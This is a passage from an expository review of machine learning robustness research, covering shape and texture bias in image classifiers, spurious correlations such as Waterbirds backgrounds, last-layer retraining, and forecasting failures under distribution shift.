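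People may also have chosen shapes because they could not recognise the textures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement among them, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category. People still often chose the shape. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign of how strong the habit is, but some people may have been unable to tell what the texture was.

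Kim and colleagues also have two criticisms of the score. First, it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Second, it depends on which labels the network may choose from. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised on average 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when they could choose from all their categories, but 20% and 30% when limited to the test's own categories. Calculated from these averages, the shape preference is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

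### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of making cues compete, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained:

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue suppressed / accuracy on the original images

They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. For local shape they used a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while mostly keeping edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the images. Here are the results for the people and six of the networks.

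| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
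| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the fine texture was removed but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With local shape disrupted, ResNet-50 kept 62% after a modern training recipe with longer runs and more varied images, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%, and people kept 76%. Modern training did not help every design; EfficientNet kept only 24%.

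The human sample was small. Each person saw only one of the five versions of an image, so about four people saw any given version. The images were also easy, because Burgert and colleagues mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. In their results for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories, but texture mattered more than the results on the selected photographs suggest.

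A bigger problem is that shuffling also creates a grid of artificial edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing them onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 fell to 54% with the edges alone and 7% with full shuffling, while ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% and 35%. Part of the standard ResNet-50's apparent reliance on local shape is therefore sensitivity to unfamiliar edges.

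The two teams also disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that the standard ResNet-50 makes little use of an object's overall form, since it lost only 17% of its accuracy when nine large pieces of the image were shuffled. Geirhos and colleagues' definition of texture includes small repeated shapes, such as the bottles in a bottle texture, and Burgert and colleagues would count some of this as local shape. The finer shuffle would also disturb nearly everything used by a network that only sees small windows. A BagNet with windows of 33 by 33 pixels reached 86% top-five accuracy on ImageNet, but the shuffled pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all windows of that size fit inside a single piece.

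### Equal damage to shape and texture

Accuracy can fall because a network relies on a cue or because the treatment was severe. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by measuring how much each treatment blurs the differences between categories. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated

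J = spread of the category averages / spread within the categories

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

J is the inverse of the ratio that measures neural collapse, calculated from hand-designed features instead of a network's own vectors. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, it has lost a quarter of its value, so the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to damage texture and smooth warping to damage shape, and compared treatments that did equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

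But Jiang and colleagues had also replaced both treatments. Warping leaves no artificial edges, and Gaussian blur weakens contours more than a bilateral filter does. Even at the settings they used before matching the damage, four of the five networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, and the average share of accuracy kept was 68% under blur and 72% under warping. The new treatments may therefore explain much of the reversal. The damage scale also depends on the chosen features, and Jiang and colleagues say their conclusions hold only for the treatments, networks and images they tested.

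### Preferring a cue and relying on it

A network can follow texture whenever texture and shape conflict, yet still classify correctly when texture is missing. Suppose a network gives each category 2 points for a matching texture and 1 point for a matching shape. An ordinary cat gets 3 points for "cat". It gets 1 point if its texture is removed and 2 if its shape is removed, and in both cases every other category gets 0. The network therefore keeps all its accuracy when either cue is missing. But a cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for "elephant" and 1 for "cat", so the network's shape preference on the conflict test is 0%.

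Preference for texture and reliance on it should therefore predict different failures. Fog hides texture, but it would not harm this network, which prefers texture without relying on it. The network would, however, misclassify a dog in a leopard-print coat every time, because the coat's texture is misleading. A network that relied on texture would fail in both cases.

Most tests have not found shape preference to be a general predictor of how well networks generalise. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained with different image alterations. Those with a stronger shape preference usually coped better with changes of style but worse with noise. In Geirhos and colleagues' results, however, the network trained on restyled images coped better with noise. The relationship seems to depend on how training produced the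 preference. Burgert and colleagues also cite a broader study, Gavrikov and Keuper's *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), as finding that neither a shape nor a texture preference reliably predicts generalisation.

The relation between shape preference and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs depends on which networks are compared. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods and found that those that preferred texture on the conflict images were more accurate. When they kept the training method fixed and compared different network designs, the networks that preferred shape were more accurate.

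Kim and colleagues therefore built a new test from separate images of clear shapes and clear textures, and scored each cue by how high the network ranked the correct category. If the correct category comes first, second and fourth for three images, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. Networks that were more sensitive to both cues were more accurate on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference in this test, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The shapes and textures come from different categories, such as clocks and strawberries, so the result may partly reflect how well a network recognises those categories. They did not test whether the scores predict accuracy under distribution shift.

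Suppression tests have the opposite weakness because they are themselves distribution shifts. A network that loses little accuracy under blur is by definition robust to blur, but neither Burgert and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested whether this robustness predicts its accuracy in snow or with a different camera. The modern ResNet-50 kept more accuracy than the standard one under all four treatments. It may rely less on each cue, or its training may have included similar alterations, a possibility Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

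### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression tests on other kinds of image, using ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets. Because these datasets differ in their number of categories, they subtracted the accuracy expected from guessing:

relative accuracy = (suppressed accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

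For example, with five equally common categories, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 50% gives a relative accuracy of (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 50%.

Disrupting shape did less harm to accuracy on medical and satellite images than on everyday photographs. Most medical networks lost a lot of accuracy without colour, which matters for diagnosis in stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was networks tested on a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Satellite networks lost the most accuracy when texture was suppressed, probably because repeated patterns distinguish a field from a residential area better than outlines do.

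These profiles suggest that a new tissue stain could harm one network's performance and a blurrier satellite camera another's, but Burgert and colleagues did not test such changes. The profiles also depend on earlier training. Satellite networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less when texture or colour was suppressed, and up to 7% more when shape was disrupted. Training every network to prefer shape would be a poor general remedy. It may do harm in medical imaging, where the cues are useful in combination, according to a skin-lesion study that Burgert and colleagues cite.

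### Models trained with language

CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' test, keeping 76% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. They suggest that captions direct training towards what an image shows and away from surface detail. But CLIP was also trained on 400 million captioned images, far more than ImageNet contains, and DeiT, which was trained without captions, kept 73%. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a later version of DeiT kept 93% under blur, and CLIP kept 85%.

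Kim and colleagues' results raise similar doubts. They tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, which learned from images alone. In their new test, all six networks had a statistically significant preference for shape, so a network can prefer shape without learning from captions. On the original conflict images, only one of the three OpenCLIP networks had a statistically significant preference for shape.

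*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) makes a closer comparison, between standard image networks and networks trained with additional guidance from language. On small conflict images, the standard networks mostly relied on texture, while the guided ones relied much more on shape. This suggests that language guidance affects whether networks favour shape or texture, though the conflict images have the problems described above.

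Models that answer questions about images can also be misled by other objects in the scene or by writing. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures their reliance on these cues by combining a misleading edit with a matched control:

reliance = P(wrong answer after the misleading edit) − P(wrong answer after the control edit)

For example, an experimenter might erase the fork from a photograph of a table, leave the knife and plate, and ask the model whether there is a fork. The control uses the same edited photograph but asks about an unrelated object that is also absent. If the model is wrong 40% of the time about the fork and 5% of the time about the other object, its reliance on the scene is the difference, 0.35. To test reliance on writing, one edit adds a sentence denying that an object is present, and its control adds a sentence that agrees with the image. Subtracting the control's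 error rate removes errors that any edit of that kind would cause. Artificial edges caused such errors in the shuffling experiments. In two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

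## Birds recognised by their background

The background of a photograph can mislead a classifier just as texture can. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to control how often this happens. They cut birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection with species labels and an outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The network has to tell waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and waterfowl such as mallards) from landbirds (all other species).

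In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a bamboo or broadleaf forest. The other 5% of each type went on the opposite background, which gives four groups of very different sizes:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test set, half of the birds of each type are on water and half on land.

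A model that uses only the background classifies 4,555 (1,057 + 3,498) of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. Its accuracy on the test set is 50%. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it misclassifies every image in the two groups where the bird and the background don't match.

Sagawa and colleagues used standard training to fit a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it estimates accuracy on new images with the same 95% correlation. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that data, so a network could misclassify all of them and still average 98.8%. Worst-group accuracy can reveal such a failure only if someone has defined the groups. The 60% shows that the network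 had learned something about the birds themselves, since using the background alone would have given 0%.

These images are artificial, but the same problem occurs with natural photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) describes classifiers that fail to recognise cows in unusual places. ImageNet contains similar correlations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note that most ImageNet photographs of butterflies also show flowers, and most of those of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the fish.

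### Why training favours the background

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to rely on a simple feature and ignore a more complex one that predicts the label equally well or better. Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of it in 2020 with images made of two halves. In one version, the top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half a car or a truck, and both halves predicted the label perfectly in training. The networks relied on the digit alone. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment and found 0% accuracy on test images that paired the digit from one class with the vehicle from the other.

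One reason for this bias is that the training signal fades once an easy cue fits most of the data. Let m be the score of the correct category minus the score of the other one. With two categories, the cross-entropy loss for an image is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the strength with which the image pushes m upwards is

1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start of training, m is about 0, so every image pushes with a strength of 0.5. Suppose the network then learns only the background. Its loss is lowest when it gives the category that the background suggests a probability of 0.95. This makes m about 2.94 for images where the bird and background agree, and −2.94 where they disagree. Images of the first kind now push with a strength of only 0.05, and images of the second kind with 0.95. The average push towards using the bird is

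0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

which is less than a fifth of its initial strength. Half of it comes from the 240 images in the two small groups, and a network can memorise that many images individually. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 seems to have done so to some extent, because it was right about all the training images in its worst group but only 60% of the test images.

The network also seems to learn the background first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one epoch, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% of a model that uses only the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this order in a simplified network. The network initially learns the spurious feature faster if

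s(2α − 1) > c

where s and c are the strengths of the spurious and the causal feature, and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With α at 0.95, a background only about 11% stronger than the bird is enough.

The last layer has a bias of its own. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analysed this bias in linear probes. Many different probes may separate the training categories, and training tends towards the one that does so with the smallest weights. Holstege and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising

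v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + … + vₙ²/λₙ

where λₖ is the variance of the vectors along direction k, and vₖ is how much the scores change when a vector moves by one standard deviation in that direction. If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1, the same reliance on the background costs 25 times less.

It is less clear that simplicity explains the failures on Waterbirds itself. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network to name the background, with the type of bird as the spurious feature. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 73.8% for a network trained to name the bird. If backgrounds were much easier to learn than birds, the network trained on backgrounds should have relied little on the birds. A strong correlation between two cues can apparently be enough to make a network use both.

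### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background might have failed to learn what the birds look like, or it might have learned this but given it too little weight. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

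| Training images | Birds on land and water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of backgrounds match the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised birds against a grey background almost as well as the network trained on grey backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an image's score was close to the sum of the scores for its background alone and its bird alone. The network thus processes the two cues almost independently and adds them at the end, so a new last layer should be able to change how much each one counts.

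Earlier approaches, including invariant risk minimisation, had tried to make the network learn a different representation. Kirichenko and colleagues left the representation as it was and replaced only the last layer, a procedure they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the training set in the ordinary way, then discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
2. Take a separate set of images with group labels. Keep all the images in the smallest group and equally many randomly chosen images from each of the others. For Waterbirds, this gives about 500 images.
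3. Compute the penultimate-layer vector of each image, which has 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50, and rescale each number to the same mean and variance.
4. Train a new last layer on these vectors, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat the last three steps ten times with different random images and average the weights.

In the balanced set, the background matches the bird only half the time, so relying on it no longer reduces the loss. The penalty matters because there are four times as many numbers per image as there are images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

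Kirichenko and colleagues tested the procedure on three more datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" often appear in contradictions. In CivilComments, it has to recognise toxic comments, which mention groups such as women or Muslims more often than other comments do.

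| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, retrained | Average, ordinary | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, the retrained network did slightly better than the network trained on balanced backgrounds from the start. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets because the averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature helps predict the label. Retraining is therefore an improvement only if the correlation between that feature and the label is likely to no longer hold, or if errors in the small groups matter more than the size of those groups suggests.

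### What determines the quality of the features

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the new last layer as a linear probe to compare how well different networks represent the causal feature.

Izmailov and colleagues first tested group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss. It needs a group label for every training image. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% with ordinary training to 90.6%. Izmailov and colleagues then retrained the last layer of both networks, after which the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90.0%. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved the last layer, even though it trains every layer.

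The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. ConvNext Large, a convolutional network pretrained on about 22,000 ImageNet categories and then on the usual 1,000, reached 88.9% with ordinary training and 97.2% with a retrained last layer. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and found that those with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. Before retraining, many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their average.

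Some methods meant to prevent overfitting had little effect on the features or made them worse. Weight decay often raised worst-group accuracy before retraining but not after, so it mostly affected the last layer. Random erasing, which blanks out a random block of each training image, lowered worst-group accuracy after retraining on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, and so encourages the network to learn the background.

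Most of the features a network needs for Waterbirds come from pretraining, which is a weakness of the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, gave it a new last layer and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. A ConvNext Large pretrained on the 22,000 categories reached 94.0% the same way, and 94.3% when they first trained all its layers on Waterbirds. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are among those 22,000 categories. The experiments on Waterbirds therefore show that training on a correlated dataset doesn't erase knowledge of birds, but not that a network can acquire this knowledge from such a dataset.

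### When the representation lacks the bird

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random initial weights. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 53.9%, little better than guessing between two categories. The same experiment on CelebA gave 39.8% before retraining and 85.0% after. CelebA has 162,770 training images, while Waterbirds has 4,795, which is probably too few to learn what distinguishes gulls from sparrows.

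The images made of two halves show that a feature can also be missing because an easier one made it unnecessary. A new last layer recognised the car or truck almost as well as a network trained on cars and trucks alone when the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it agreed in all of them.

A control experiment shows why high accuracy after retraining can be misleading. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the digits 0 and 1, then trained a new last layer to tell coats from dresses in the bottom half of the combined images. It reached 92.1% accuracy, about the same as for a network that had seen coats and dresses during its original training but could always rely on the digit. The new layer in the digit-only network may have used general-purpose features such as edges, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network had learned anything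 about clothing.

The procedure may also be less effective outside the standard datasets. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but still leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Izmailov and colleagues saw little benefit when the network had to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Most images of patients with the condition also show a chest drain used to treat it. They concluded that the last layer probably already weighted the features well. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) therefore intervenes earlier, where a trained convolutional network combines its features into a single vector.

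### When nobody knows the groups

Last-layer retraining needs images that break the correlation between bird and background. Waterbirds has plenty because Sagawa and colleagues put half of the birds in the validation set on the wrong background. They warn that a validation set taken at random from the training data would be just as skewed. In practice, someone has to suspect that the model relies on the background, label the groups and find enough exceptions.

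In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, which they called a free lunch. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that neural collapse explained this. Most waterbirds are on water, so a last layer aligned with their average would be biased, and retraining on held-out images, which don't collapse, might remove the bias. But the training images did not collapse on any of the four datasets described above, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

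Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When both were equally balanced, it did not beat ordinary training on all the data. They attributed the apparent benefit of retraining to comparisons with poorly trained networks and, on Waterbirds, to the more balanced validation set.

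A network's own mistakes can partly replace group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gives the correct label and γ is an adjustable constant (a further factor balances the categories). Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 when the background agrees with the bird and 0.05 when it doesn't. With γ at 3.3, each image in the small groups then counts about 19 times as much as the others, which balances a 95% correlation almost exactly. Hill and colleagues explain the method's success by this hidden balancing. It works only as far as the errors coincide with the small groups, and a mislabelled image also receives a large weight.

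Holstege and colleagues tried to remove the last layer's bias without any information about groups. Their method, whitening, rescales the penultimate-layer vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which makes all the λₖ in the formula above equal to 1. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA, but made no statistically significant difference on MultiNLI. Whitening relies on spurious features having large variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not be a simple, high-variance feature, and that the network may need them to determine whether one sentence follows from another.

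Both teams ran their main experiments on ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small and old by 2026 standards. The ConvNext results from 2022 suggest that better features in larger pretrained models reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a new last layer still added 8 points to worst-group accuracy.

### Failures in the readout and in the representation

When a network fails because a correlation breaks, the representation may lack the causal feature, or the problem may be in the readout, the last layer, which turns the representation into scores. Retraining gives a rough estimate of how much each contributes to the failure. Kirichenko and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that each of five categories usually had its own colour in training, then measured worst-group accuracy on digits with random colours.

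| Training digits in their category's usual colour | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on randomly coloured digits reached 94.5% accuracy. With a 95% correlation between colour and digit, ordinary training fell 53.7 points short of that. A new last layer recovered 50.8 of those points, so nearly all of the failure was in the original last layer. At a correlation of 100%, a new last layer recovered 77.3 of the 94.5 points lost. The representation lacked the information needed to recover the other 17.2, or at least a linear layer could not extract it.

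The remedy depends on whether the readout or the representation has failed. On Waterbirds, 500 balanced images were enough to fix the readout, because the network already had the features. The same images were far too few to build a representation, and when Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on them, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. If the representation lacks the causal feature, the remedy is more varied training data or better pretraining.

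The point where the readout begins is partly a choice, since every layer weights the output of the one before. The preference for texture over shape is an example. Kirichenko and colleagues raised an ImageNet network's shape preference from 21% to 34% by retraining its last layer on restyled photographs, while training the whole network on such photographs had raised it to 81%. By this test, most of the preference for texture lies in the representation. But Mummadi and colleagues had changed a network's shape preference considerably just by rescaling its internal signals, so the earlier layers may contain information about shape that they pass on too weakly for a new last layer to use.

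A readout failure is also hard to predict from the representation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with eight combinations of settings such as learning rate and weight decay. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. A linear probe for bird type would have found good features in all eight networks, including the one that misclassified three quarters of its worst group.

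## Forecasting failure from the geometry of familiar classes

Retraining the last layer shows where a failure on Waterbirds came from, but it requires images that break the correlation between bird and background. A forecast has to work without them. The simplest forecast uses accuracy instead of the representation. If one network is more accurate than another on familiar images, it will probably be more accurate on shifted images too.

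### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this forecast on more than 3,000 trained models. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution (ID accuracy) and on data from a second distribution (OOD accuracy), and plotted one against the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On these axes the models usually lay close to a straight line:

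Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Suppose the slope a is 1 and the intercept b is −0.5. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1 on the ID axis and 0.5 on the OOD axis, which corresponds to 69.1% OOD accuracy. A model with 97.7% ID accuracy has values of 2 and 1.5, which corresponds to 93.3% OOD accuracy. Accuracy falls by 15 points for the first model and about 4 for the second, though both lie on the same line.

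The table shows how closely the models followed the line on five shifts. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of similar images | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
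| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 0.984 | 162 |
| Photographs from wildlife cameras | Cameras in other locations | 0.881 | 66 |

The last row covers only models pretrained on ImageNet. Models trained from scratch on the wildlife photographs followed a different line, and less closely (0.536).

Theory had not predicted this regularity. The known guarantees only limit the gap between the two accuracies, using some measure of the distance between the distributions, and they allow models with equal ID accuracy to differ widely after the shift. Yet when Miller and colleagues changed a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data, it moved along the line. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare each new image with stored training images much as exemplar theory describes, lay on the same line as deep networks. On these shifts,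 models with the same ID accuracy had similar accuracy after the shift, however they represented their categories.

Exceptions to the line included CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model has to recognise tumours at a hospital absent from its training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Hospitals differ in their stains and imaging procedures, and these differences affected some models much more than others. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the spread but did not remove it.

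Even where the linear relationship holds, fitting the line requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, because a and b differ from shift to shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that avoids the need for labels by measuring how often pairs of networks give the same answer, but it still requires unlabelled images from the new distribution. Without such images, ID accuracy can only rank the models.

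### Effective robustness and CLIP

A model above the line does better after the shift than its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. Researchers call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted by the line

In the example above, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy and 80% OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of 10.9 points. A model that improves on both ID and OOD data by moving along the line gains no effective robustness. The measure thus separates methods that make a model better in general from those that help specifically with the shift.

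CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, is the best-known case of high effective robustness. It can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, by matching each photograph to a short description of a category. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP was about as accurate on ImageNet as a standard ResNet, but far more accurate on sketches, artistic renderings and objects in unusual positions.

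CLIP's departure from the line depends partly on what counts as a distribution shift. The ResNet was trained on ImageNet, so sketches are a shift for it. CLIP was trained on images from across the web, so neither set is its training distribution, and sketches may be as familiar to it as photographs. The comparison shows that two networks with equal ImageNet accuracy can fail very differently on other data, but not whether CLIP learned something from photographs that carries over to sketches or was simply trained on more sketches.

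### Images on which better networks do worse

Average accuracy over all shifted images can rise while accuracy on some of them falls. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that even if networks with higher ID accuracy are nearly always better after a shift, this would not show that spurious features are a minor problem in practice.

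Suppose 800 of 1,000 shifted photographs show animals by day and 200 show them at night. One network classifies 75% of the day photographs and 50% of the night photographs correctly, which averages 70%. A second network, which has higher ID accuracy and relies more on daylight colours, classifies 88% and 30% correctly, which averages 76.4%. The second network is more accurate on the shifted photographs overall, but much less accurate on those taken at night.

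To find such subsets without knowing what the images have in common, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 networks per dataset and recorded which shifted images each network classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of a given size for which ID and OOD accuracy had the lowest possible correlation across networks. Because such a search can find accidental patterns, they measured the final correlation on networks not used in the search.

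Networks were trained on pictures from three camera locations in Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, and tested on pictures from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 across all test images but −0.77 on 1,000 selected images, about 16% of the total. The selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out tended to be in daylight and in the middle of the picture. On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images, so including the other 23% was enough to make it strongly positive. In PACS, where the networks had to recognise objects in sketches, only about 6% of the images formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

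Wrong labels could produce the same reversal, since a better network disagrees with a wrong label more often. But the correlation was close to zero on the images that networks misclassified most often, where wrong labels should be common. The reversal also persisted when the search and the final test used different families of network designs, although its strength changed.

A negative correlation does not prove that a spurious feature is present. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the category, can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. The drop in OOD accuracy may also be small, because a correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, not how far it falls. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint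 that the positive correlation is often an artefact of aggregation, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it can be.

The search needs the correct labels of the shifted images, so it can't be used to forecast failure. As a simpler alternative, Salaudeen and colleagues picked the shifted images whose CLIP vectors were farthest from those of the training images. On these images the correlation was often positive, sometimes more strongly than on randomly chosen images. A detector based on distance would therefore miss many of the images on which better networks do worse.

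### Clouds of vectors and the dimensions that separate them

ID accuracy is even less useful for predicting performance when the shift brings new categories. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for better predictors in the vectors of familiar images. They compare their approach to medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone understood the mechanism. Each of their markers is a single number calculated only from the network and its familiar data.

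Their markers describe object manifolds. The manifold of "dog" consists of the penultimate-layer vectors of all dog images and all the points between them. Including the points in between makes no difference to a linear classifier, because if a flat boundary has all the dog vectors on one side, everything between them is on that side too.

A penultimate layer often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to separate almost any two sets of 50 points, so separability by itself is not very informative. Chou and colleagues therefore make the task harder with a random projection, which reduces each vector to n numbers. The projection can make separate clouds overlap, just as two balls that are well apart in a room can cast overlapping shadows on a wall. If the balls are small and far apart, their shadows will be separate on most walls. Similarly, some pairs of clouds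 stay separable with a much smaller n than others.

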